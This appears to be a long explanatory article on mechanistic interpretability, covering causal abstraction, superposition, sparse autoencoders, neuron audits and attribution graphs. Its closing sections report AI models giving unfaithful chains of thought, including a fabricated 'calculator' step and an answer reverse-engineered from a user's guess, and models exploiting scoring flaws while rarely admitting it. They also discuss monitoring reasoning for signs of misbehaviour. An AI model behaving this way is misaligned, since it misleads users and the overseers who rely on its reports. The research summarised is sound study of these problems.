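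A simple algorithm for the name task has one internal variable, R, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. If it is the second, the algorithm outputs the first name, and vice versa. For the original sentence, R is "second" and the output is "Mary". For "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", R is "first". If a researcher copies that value of R into the algorithm's run on the original sentence, the output changes to "John". She then makes the matching change in the network by copying the activations aligned with R from one run into the other. If the network also changes its answer to "John", the two match. In symbols, for an original sentence x and another sentence x′, the test is whether

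N(x, h ← h(x′)) = A(x, R ← R(x′)),

where N is the network's answer, A is the algorithm's and h stands for the activations aligned with R. The share of sentence pairs that pass is called interchange intervention accuracy. The swap inside the network is just activation patching, but now the algorithm predicts what it should do.

R may not correspond to particular neurons, so Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of a layer's activations and looks for R along the new axes. R can then be a direction in the layer, as the concept of stripes is in TCAV. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that many of the formal versions of causal abstraction are special cases of one definition.

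### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

A circuit or an algorithm that passes these tests may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only A is 1, checks whether only B is 1, and outputs 1 if either is true.

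The researchers first looked for circuits and found 85 that gave the right answer every time on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as "A and B". Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, making more than 45,000 in all. Next they started from algorithms, testing only two of the 56 they had listed. Both fitted, and there were 159 ways to align them with the network that gave perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Most of these explanations are incompatible, because they differ on which intermediate steps the network computes or where it computes them.

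Larger networks made the problem worse. Increasing the number of neurons in each hidden layer from two to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

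Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses to this. A pragmatist can accept many explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps someone to control it. Someone who wants a single explanation needs stricter criteria. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one in their experiments, and it seems odd to reject a completely different account because it has one more neuron. They think it is more promising to require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving any part out, or to pass several different kinds of test. A unique explanation may also be unattainable. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, that posit different things but make the same predictions.

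Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over from tiny logic networks to language models, which are very different, but they argue that anyone who thinks it disappears at larger scale should show why. GPT-2's name circuit is at least a mild case of the problem, since the versions with 13 and 26 heads are both faithful.

### An algorithm that fits untrained networks

Geiger and colleagues' rotations are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation between network and algorithm can be as complicated as the researcher likes, any algorithm fits any network that meets five conditions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. No layer may lose information about the input, and every output must remain reachable from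 every layer. The network must be large enough, and suitably laid out, for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in order. It must also give the right answers.

Roughly, this happens because each input produces its own activations if no information is lost. A complicated enough translation can use them to identify the input, calculate what the algorithm's variable should be, and choose new activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The translation itself is then performing the algorithm's computation, which Sutter and colleagues call a form of extreme overfitting.

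They also showed that ordinary training can find such translations. They tested this on the name task, using language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million weights. Flexible translations aligned the algorithm for the name task perfectly with models whose weights were still random. Two of the smaller models fail at the task even after full training, and flexible translations aligned the algorithm with those too, though less accurately. (These networks don't meet the fifth condition, so the theorem doesn't cover them.) By contrast, linear translations came close to a perfect fit only in a fully trained model that could do the task.

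However, there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, so researchers who allow only linear translations may miss a real mechanism. If they allow any translation at all, they will find mechanisms that aren't there. The same dilemma arose with probes, because a powerful classifier could learn random labels, and Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never fully resolved it.

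### Predicting new behaviour

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies that the theorem is correct but less damaging than it seems. It holds that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that fits it, but that most of those algorithms explain very little. People usually want to understand more than a network's behavior on the inputs they have tested, so a good explanation should also predict what it will do with new ones. If a child judges whether two pairs of pictures match by first comparing the pictures within each pair, she should also be able to do it with arrows. A translation tailored to the tested inputs gives no reason to expect this kind of generalization.

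The paper cites some evidence that this standard works in practice. Jing Huang and colleagues used linear translations to locate variables in language models, and found that these helped predict how the models would handle variants of a task, where other prediction methods could fail. Sutter and colleagues also say that their theorem does not guarantee that a translation will work on unseen inputs. However, the reply concedes that causal abstraction isn't enough without prediction.

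Wang and colleagues had already tried a test of this sort. If the model finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, it should make more errors when both names appear twice, as in "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was happy. John gave a drink to". On such sentences, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra mention was of John instead of Mary, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the longer text did not cause the errors. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition. But it still gave the right name the higher probability 77% of the time, and the simple algorithm can't explain that, because it would discard both names. Wang and colleagues also admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

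### Larger models and a shared benchmark

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task and model to study the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong. It puts the model's accuracy at about 80%, well below Wang and colleagues' 99.3%, probably because they compared only the two names and ignored every other word the model might prefer.

Researchers understand larger models in less detail. In GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads that directly affect the output, but not all of them attend to the two names. Researchers at Anthropic have since traced circuits in the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku using a different method, attribution graphs.

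*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for finding out which methods work beyond GPT-2 small. It has four tasks: naming the indirect object, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, which is nearly 70 times larger. The benchmark fixes the replacement inputs in advance, which addresses some of the problems that Miller and colleagues raised. It also scores each method on circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so that nobody can choose the size that makes a method look best.

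Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers had used faithfulness for two purposes. Some wanted to find the parts that help a model succeed, while others wanted to reproduce its behaviour, including its mistakes. For example, leaving out the negative name movers may raise a circuit's score for the right name but makes the circuit less like the model. The benchmark therefore has two measures, both based on f(k), which compares a circuit containing a proportion k of the connections with the whole model. It is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, after subtracting from each the value that remains when every component is knocked out. The first measure, ∫ f(k) dk, should be high, and the second, ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, should be close to zero.

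The best methods for finding circuits either learned which parts to keep or estimated the effect of each patch, often using gradients. Distributed alignment search did best at finding variables, while sparse autoencoders did no better than the network's own neurons. These results help researchers choose a method, but locating the important parts of Llama does not explain what each part does, which is what Wang and colleagues tried to explain for GPT-2.

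Later that year, other researchers submitted new methods to the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects improved the search for circuits, and that non-linear translations substantially improved the search for variables. These translations might have found real variables that a rotation misses, but Sutter and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because a more flexible translation can score better even if the network doesn't use the variable. The benchmark's private test for the name task guards against simple memorisation by using names and objects that do not appear in the public data. A further check, as with heatmaps, is to apply the same method to a network with random weights and see whether it finds the variable there too.

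## The neuron that responded to cats and cars

Most of the attention heads in GPT-2's name circuit have roles that a person can describe in a phrase. But Wang and colleagues left the MLPs in place, which contain the model's neurons. A neuron is a single unit of a layer, like units A and B in the first lending model. If every neuron stood for one recognisable thing, a researcher could explain much of a network by listing its active neurons. A neuron in an image classifier became the standard example of why this seemed impossible.

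The classifier was InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which Google researchers built in 2014. Kim and colleagues linked stripes to zebras in the same network. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported that the network's neuron 4e:55 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated images to excite the neuron as much as possible, they saw cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They considered whether these had something in common and decided that they didn't. Cammarata now thinks that decision was a mistake, but by the time he changed his mind the example had helped to turn much of the field away from neurons.

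Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Language models appeared to be full of such neurons. In a small model that Anthropic researchers studied in 2023, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more learned features than it has neurons. A learned feature is something the network has come to represent, such as a cat's face, unlike an input feature such as a pixel. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains why superposition would be useful. If each neuron stood for one concept, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts, and dogs alone would take up several of them.

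A network can get around this limit by giving each feature a direction across several neurons. In a made-up layer with two neurons, three features could have these directions:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Car front | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Snail | 0 | −1 |

The three directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's numbers, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. For a cat face, the activations are (0.87, 0.5). The reading for "cat face" is 0.87² + 0.5², or about 1, while the readings for "car front" and "snail" are both about −0.5, which become zero. Two neurons can therefore store three features that a later layer can read separately.

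This works only if the features seldom occur together. If a cat sits in front of a car, the activations add up to (0, 1), and the readings for "cat face" and "car front" both drop to 0.5. If a snail is there too, the activations cancel out and all three readings are zero. Researchers therefore expect superposition when features are sparse, that is, when each is absent from most inputs.

Neuron 2 responds equally to cat faces and car fronts, so someone who studied only that neuron would call it polysemantic. The two features share a neuron only because the network has too few neurons to give each feature its own, so it would be pointless to look for something cats and cars have in common.

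Anthropic researchers showed in 2022 that tiny networks trained on artificial data store features in this way. In real data, features often occur together, as whiskers do with a cat's face. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied superposition in idealised settings, where features are sparse and uncorrelated.

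Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as the observation and superposition as one possible explanation of it. Suppose the layer had only two features, "cat face" at (0.71, 0.71) and "car front" at (−0.71, 0.71). Neuron 2 would still respond to both, but the layer would have as many neurons as features, and the features would be at right angles, so they wouldn't interfere.

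### Separating the features with a second network

If a network does use superposition, a researcher has to find the directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, the kind of second network that De Santis and colleagues used to find concepts for their bottleneck. It has two parts. The encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

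f = max(0, Wx + b), and x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ + c.

Training sets the weights W, the constants b and c, and the directions dᵢ, which make up the dictionary. It does so by minimising a loss with two terms:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each input with only a few of them. The researcher chooses λ, which determines how much accuracy to trade for sparsity, and fixes the length of each direction at 1. (Otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions.)

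The sparsity term favours the cat direction over the individual neurons. If a cat face produces activations of (0.87, 0.5) and λ is 0.1, a dictionary containing the cat direction can rebuild them with one feature at strength 1, giving a loss of 0.1. A dictionary containing only the two neurons needs strengths of 0.87 and 0.5, giving a loss of about 0.14. Over many inputs, training should therefore find the directions that recur in the data, if there are any.

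The autoencoder finds the directions but doesn't label them. To label a feature, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most strongly and describe what these have in common, or ask a language model to do so. Mint's *Researchers are figuring out how large language models work* describes how Anthropic did this in 2024 for Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial language model. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it.

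Steering tests a label by changing the feature and watching the output. The researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations, or holds the feature at a fixed strength, while the model writes. When Anthropic's researchers held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to this version. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability Goodfire Lights the Way to AI Safety* recommends it as an intuitive demonstration of what such features can do.

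This is causal evidence that the direction can make the model talk about the bridge, which a probe alone does not provide. It is weaker evidence about the feature's ordinary role, because a strength of ten times the maximum never occurs in normal use. Steering also cannot show that the feature responds to every mention of the bridge, or that it responds only to the bridge.

### Autoencoders against simpler methods

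By 2025 researchers had begun to ask whether these features were better at practical tasks than tools that need less computation. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They compared an ordinary linear probe, trained on a model's activations, with probes that could use only a few autoencoder features. They tested both on new requests, including jailbreaks, which are disguised to get past a model's safeguards.

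The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of request. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. About twenty features fitted them and did well on similar requests, but were clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed about half the gap. The team then made work on autoencoders a lower priority.

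Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues compared more methods in *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark with 500 concepts and two of Google's Gemma 2 models. For the steering task, each method had to make the model work a concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that got a zero on any one of them scored zero overall.

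Asking for the concept in the prompt did best, averaging about 0.89, followed by finetuning (further training of the model's weights). Autoencoder features averaged about 0.17. They also did badly at detecting concepts in text, scoring about 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average activations for texts with the concept, minus the average for texts without it, gave a direction that scored 0.94.

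A third result casts doubt on the labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap, Tim Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models whose weights were still random. Automatically generated labels for these autoencoders' features scored about as well as labels for features from trained models. As with the randomisation test for heatmaps, a good score alone can't show that the explanation describes something the model learned. An autoencoder may pick up structure already in the text, such as which word the model has just read. Heap and colleagues did find signs that trained models' features were more abstract, a difference the usual scores didn't capture.

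Defenders of autoencoders reply that researchers chose the wrong features or the wrong tasks. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), distinguish features that respond to a concept from features that make the model write about it. Leaving out features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. Kenny Peng and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that DeepMind's test and *AxBench* both named the concept in advance. Someone who already has examples of harmful requests can train a probe, but a probe won't reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. This is a good reason to keep autoencoders for exploration, though the accuracy of their labels then matters more.

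### What cats and cars have in common

All of this work assumed that neurons were too tangled to study directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata argued that this assumption was wrong and said he had helped to spread it. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

He now thinks neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape, which the pointed face of a cat shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train to the list, and reports that he spotted the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model.

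The examples that don't activate the neuron are as important as the ones that do. Hindustan Times mentions two that don't, a dobermann's face and a snail's shell. If the neuron simply responded to animal faces and vehicles, the dobermann should activate it and the pool table should not.

Cammarata also reconsidered the main evidence for superposition in *Zoom In*, which was a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. He and Olah had thought the network was storing the car feature in those neurons so that later neurons could read it back. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he never saw a second example.

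He attributes most apparently polysemantic neurons to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to new patterns related to those it has already learned during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Seen only at the end of training, the neuron would look like an arbitrary mixture.

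To support this, he trained new versions of InceptionV1 with a more modern architecture but the same size and training data. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original, but he judged 99–100% of those in the new version easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were at work, neurons in smaller networks should respond to more unrelated things. He reports that they instead covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is his best evidence against superposition in image models, although it depends on his judgement of what counts as interpretable.

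### Ninety per cent of neuron poles

The essay's best-known figure for language models comes from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He counts poles, the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range, because a neuron may do one job when its activation is high and another when it is far below zero. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

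These percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats. An auditor who counted those weak responses as separate jobs would get a lower figure. Cammarata says he included a number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one. He calls the whole essay a working hypothesis, and it has not been peer-reviewed.

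The 90% figure is not directly comparable with a result from 2023, though many readers compared them. That year, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. A language model described each neuron, and the researchers scored the description by how well it could be used to predict the neuron's activations, word by word. That is a much stricter requirement than having one main job.

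Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Since the model hasn't changed, the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different standard.

### How other researchers responded

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. His complaint is hard to dismiss, because a determined reader can find a link between almost any two things. One test would be to mix the strongest examples from two randomly chosen neurons and see how often an auditor still reported a single meaning.

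In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) replace some of these judgements with measurements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each run, the model's prediction loss (its training measure of error) rose by only 2.9%. They also traced which other neurons drove each neuron and which used its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but the researchers concede that some are genuinely polysemantic.

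They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether it predicted the neuron's activity. A second model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. That is an easy comparison, since a random passage will seldom be about whatever the neuron detects. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which goes well beyond noticing a pattern in the top examples.

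The result about weak activations may be less encouraging for larger models. In the post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. Nobody could read that many labels to explain one word, however accurate they were. The group has not yet tested the 90% claim itself.

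In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the labels would also be accurate on unusual text, and wants to see results for gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Researchers turned to interpretability partly to predict what a model would do in unfamiliar situations, and a label that works only on ordinary text would not help with that.

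### When a label fits the strongest examples

The original label for neuron 4e:55 fitted the images that excited it most, but it was incomplete because it gave no reason to expect a response to a fox or a pool table. The new label covers more cases, but it may also need revision. Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised his essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape. Someone who took "V shape" literally might expect a bare V drawn on white paper to excite the neuron as much as a cat does, and would need to test that.

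A label can also leave out what a neuron does to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in prompts about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", which the automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention.

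Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for interpreting individual neurons, though a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times. They also found that facts are spread across many neurons, so a correct label for one neuron is only part of an explanation.

Incomplete labels can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers chose neurons by what activated them and what they added to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as autoencoder features had in DeepMind's test. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had hidden in models.

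Ruling out hidden behaviour is much harder. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda worries researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. He gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Researchers could label both neurons correctly and still miss the plan.

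## How Claude adds two numbers, and how it says it does

A correct label for a neuron explains one part of a network, but an answer from a language model depends on many parts working in sequence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced some of these sequences in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, its explanation did not match the process they had traced.

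### Two paths to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the rough size of a sum and its last digit separately. When it adds 36 and 59, a learned feature on one path for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for a sum near 92. On the other path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

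To see what each feature responded to, the researchers gave Claude all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where the feature was active. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as an evenly spaced grid of points, and a feature for a particular rough total appears as a diagonal band. The last-digit features work like a memorised addition table, which many people also have. The rest of the method, estimating the total and then correcting its last digit, is less familiar because schools don't usually teach it.

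Claude uses the same features outside arithmetic problems. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It was also active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which came out in 1995, or 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Claude's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature sets the last digit.

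### Building an attribution graph

The researchers found these paths with an attribution graph, a diagram of how learned features affect each other and the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one.

They start by training a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the activations it is given, a transcoder reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of every later MLP. If xₗ is a token's list of numbers at layer l, the feature strengths aₗ and the predicted MLP output ŷₗ are

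aₗ = J(Wₗxₗ), and ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ.

J sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training sets W and D much as it does for a sparse autoencoder, but it penalises errors in ŷₗ, summed over all the layers. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

This substitute is a rough copy. On a small 18-layer test model, its most likely next token matched the original's only half the time, though the test left out the easiest tokens. The researchers therefore correct it separately for every prompt by adding back whatever it got wrong. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. They make the copy's output match the model's exactly on that prompt, but this is no evidence that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected copy to an approximation of a curve near a point, where a good match at the point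 is little evidence of a good match further away.

The next step is to hold the attention weights fixed at the values they had on this prompt, along with a step that rescales the activations. The effect of one feature on a later one is then simple multiplication:

effect of s on t = aₛ × wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the strength of the earlier feature and wₛₜ is the weight of the connection between them. The effects on a feature add up to its strength before the threshold. In a made-up case, a feature for "ends in 6" has a strength of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to the feature for a 6 plus a 9, so it contributes 1. A feature for "ends in 9" contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and an error node contributes −0.2. The total is 2. If the threshold is 1.5, the later feature becomes active, though neither digit would have been enough alone.

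Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A pruning program removes about nine tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about a fifth. The pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group similar features by hand and draw a much simpler diagram.

Finally, the researchers test the graph on the original model. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, it appeared to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, while also taking a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is close to activation patching, except that the researchers exchanged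 learned features instead of the outputs of whole heads.

Some of these tests are less demanding than they look, because the procedure fixes the activations in earlier layers, which guarantees that certain effects will agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in Claude's output, and they chose their labels and groups before running the tests.

### What the graph leaves out

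Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small part of what happened inside the model. For instance, when Claude wrote rhyming couplets, the researchers found features for the rhyming word before it had started the second line, but only in about half of the poems. In the other poems, either Claude had not planned the rhyme or the transcoder had no features for the planned words.

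Because the method fixes the attention weights, the graph shows what information a head moved between tokens, but not why the head attended to those tokens. In a French prompt that asked for an opposite, an important interaction between "opposite" and "large" seemed to work by changing where heads attended, so it was missing from the graph. Researchers at Anthropic have since extended the method to attention.

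Because of these gaps, a step that is missing from a graph may still have happened. Claude could have carried a 1 in the computation that the error nodes stand for. However, the two paths are enough to produce 95. Replacing a last-digit feature also changed the year in the *Polymer* citation as predicted, which is good evidence for the last-digit path, and there is no comparable evidence for carrying.

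### Claude's own account

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Children learn to add this way in school, but it doesn't accurately describe how Claude got the answer. The researchers also traced the answer "95" in that conversation and found the same features as before, so Claude hadn't switched to the school method.

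Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch comes from training. Claude learned to add because training strengthened whatever calculations gave the right digits. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations of their own methods in its training text. Neither process requires the explanation to match the calculation.

Claude gave this explanation after it had answered. Many models now write out their reasoning first, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This text has a better chance of being faithful, because the model can use what it has already written as it continues. But the model can also write down steps it never took. velocityeleven's *Tracing Thought in Language Models* retells an example in which Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down. Claude wrote that, "using a calculator", the cosine was about −0.8939, when it is about 0.755. Claude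 had no calculator, and the attribution graph showed no evidence of the calculation.

In another version of the question, the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude then gave the cosine as 0.8, apparently by working backwards from the user's answer. A reader who checked only the written steps would find nothing wrong, because 5 × 0.8 is 4.

### Hints that models used but did not mention

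Tracing a chain of thought through a network takes a lot of work, so most tests of faithfulness change the prompt instead. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced an influential version in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with worked examples, with the options in the examples reordered so that the right answer was always (A). Across 13 kinds of task, biases like this one moved the models towards the suggested answer and lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

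The models' reasoning changed to support the biased answers. In one example, a model had to judge whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a plausible sentence. Without the bias, it explained that Rooney is a footballer and that the eighteen is part of a football pitch. With the bias, it wrote that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf, and chose "implausible". Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

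These models are long out of date and had no special training in reasoning. Anthropic repeated the test on models with such training in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. This was better than the older kind of model, but most of the explanations still left out a hint that had probably decided the answer.

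Claude's unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than its faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the unfaithfulness. Further training on getting the right answer made the chains of thought more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. The researchers also trained models in six settings where they could earn points by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit it in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

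A model can easily leave a hint that gives away the answer out of its chain of thought, though, because copying the answer takes no reasoning. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tried more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When using a hint required several steps of reasoning, the model's chain of thought almost always showed them. Anthropic's low percentages therefore apply to influences that a model can act on without writing anything down, and they probably understate how much the chain of thought reveals about difficult work.

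### An explanation, or something to monitor

Researchers draw different conclusions from these results, partly because they want different things from the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Fazl Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy explanation. They reviewed 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that about a quarter treated chain of thought as an interpretability technique.

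Part of their argument is that a language model computes many things in parallel across its layers, whereas a chain of thought has to present one step after another. For example, Claude adds two numbers along two parallel paths but describes a sequence when it says "I carried the 1". They also describe models that make a mistake in one written step and use the correct value in a later one without comment, which suggests that the model did not get its answer from the written step. They want researchers to check a chain of thought by intervening on it before treating it as an explanation, for example by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

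In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues defend a more modest use of a model's written reasoning, in which people or other AI systems read it for signs that the model intends to misbehave. Their main reason is that a model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it has to produce the next token, so for a sufficiently hard task it must store intermediate results in the text. Models also tend to write down their intentions even when they don't need to, though further training could remove this habit.

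The two papers are mostly compatible. A borrower who was refused a loan needs the model's reasoning to include the factor that decided her case. A monitor can catch a plan to cheat if the reasoning mentions it, even if the reasoning leaves out many other influences. But finding nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence, as Anthropic's results on exploited scoring show. Korbak and colleagues accept that monitoring is imperfect and could stop working. They ask developers to measure how well it works for each new model and to consider the result before training or releasing the model. Gizmodo pointed out a year later that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote the paper, including Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

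### Testing whether a model can observe itself

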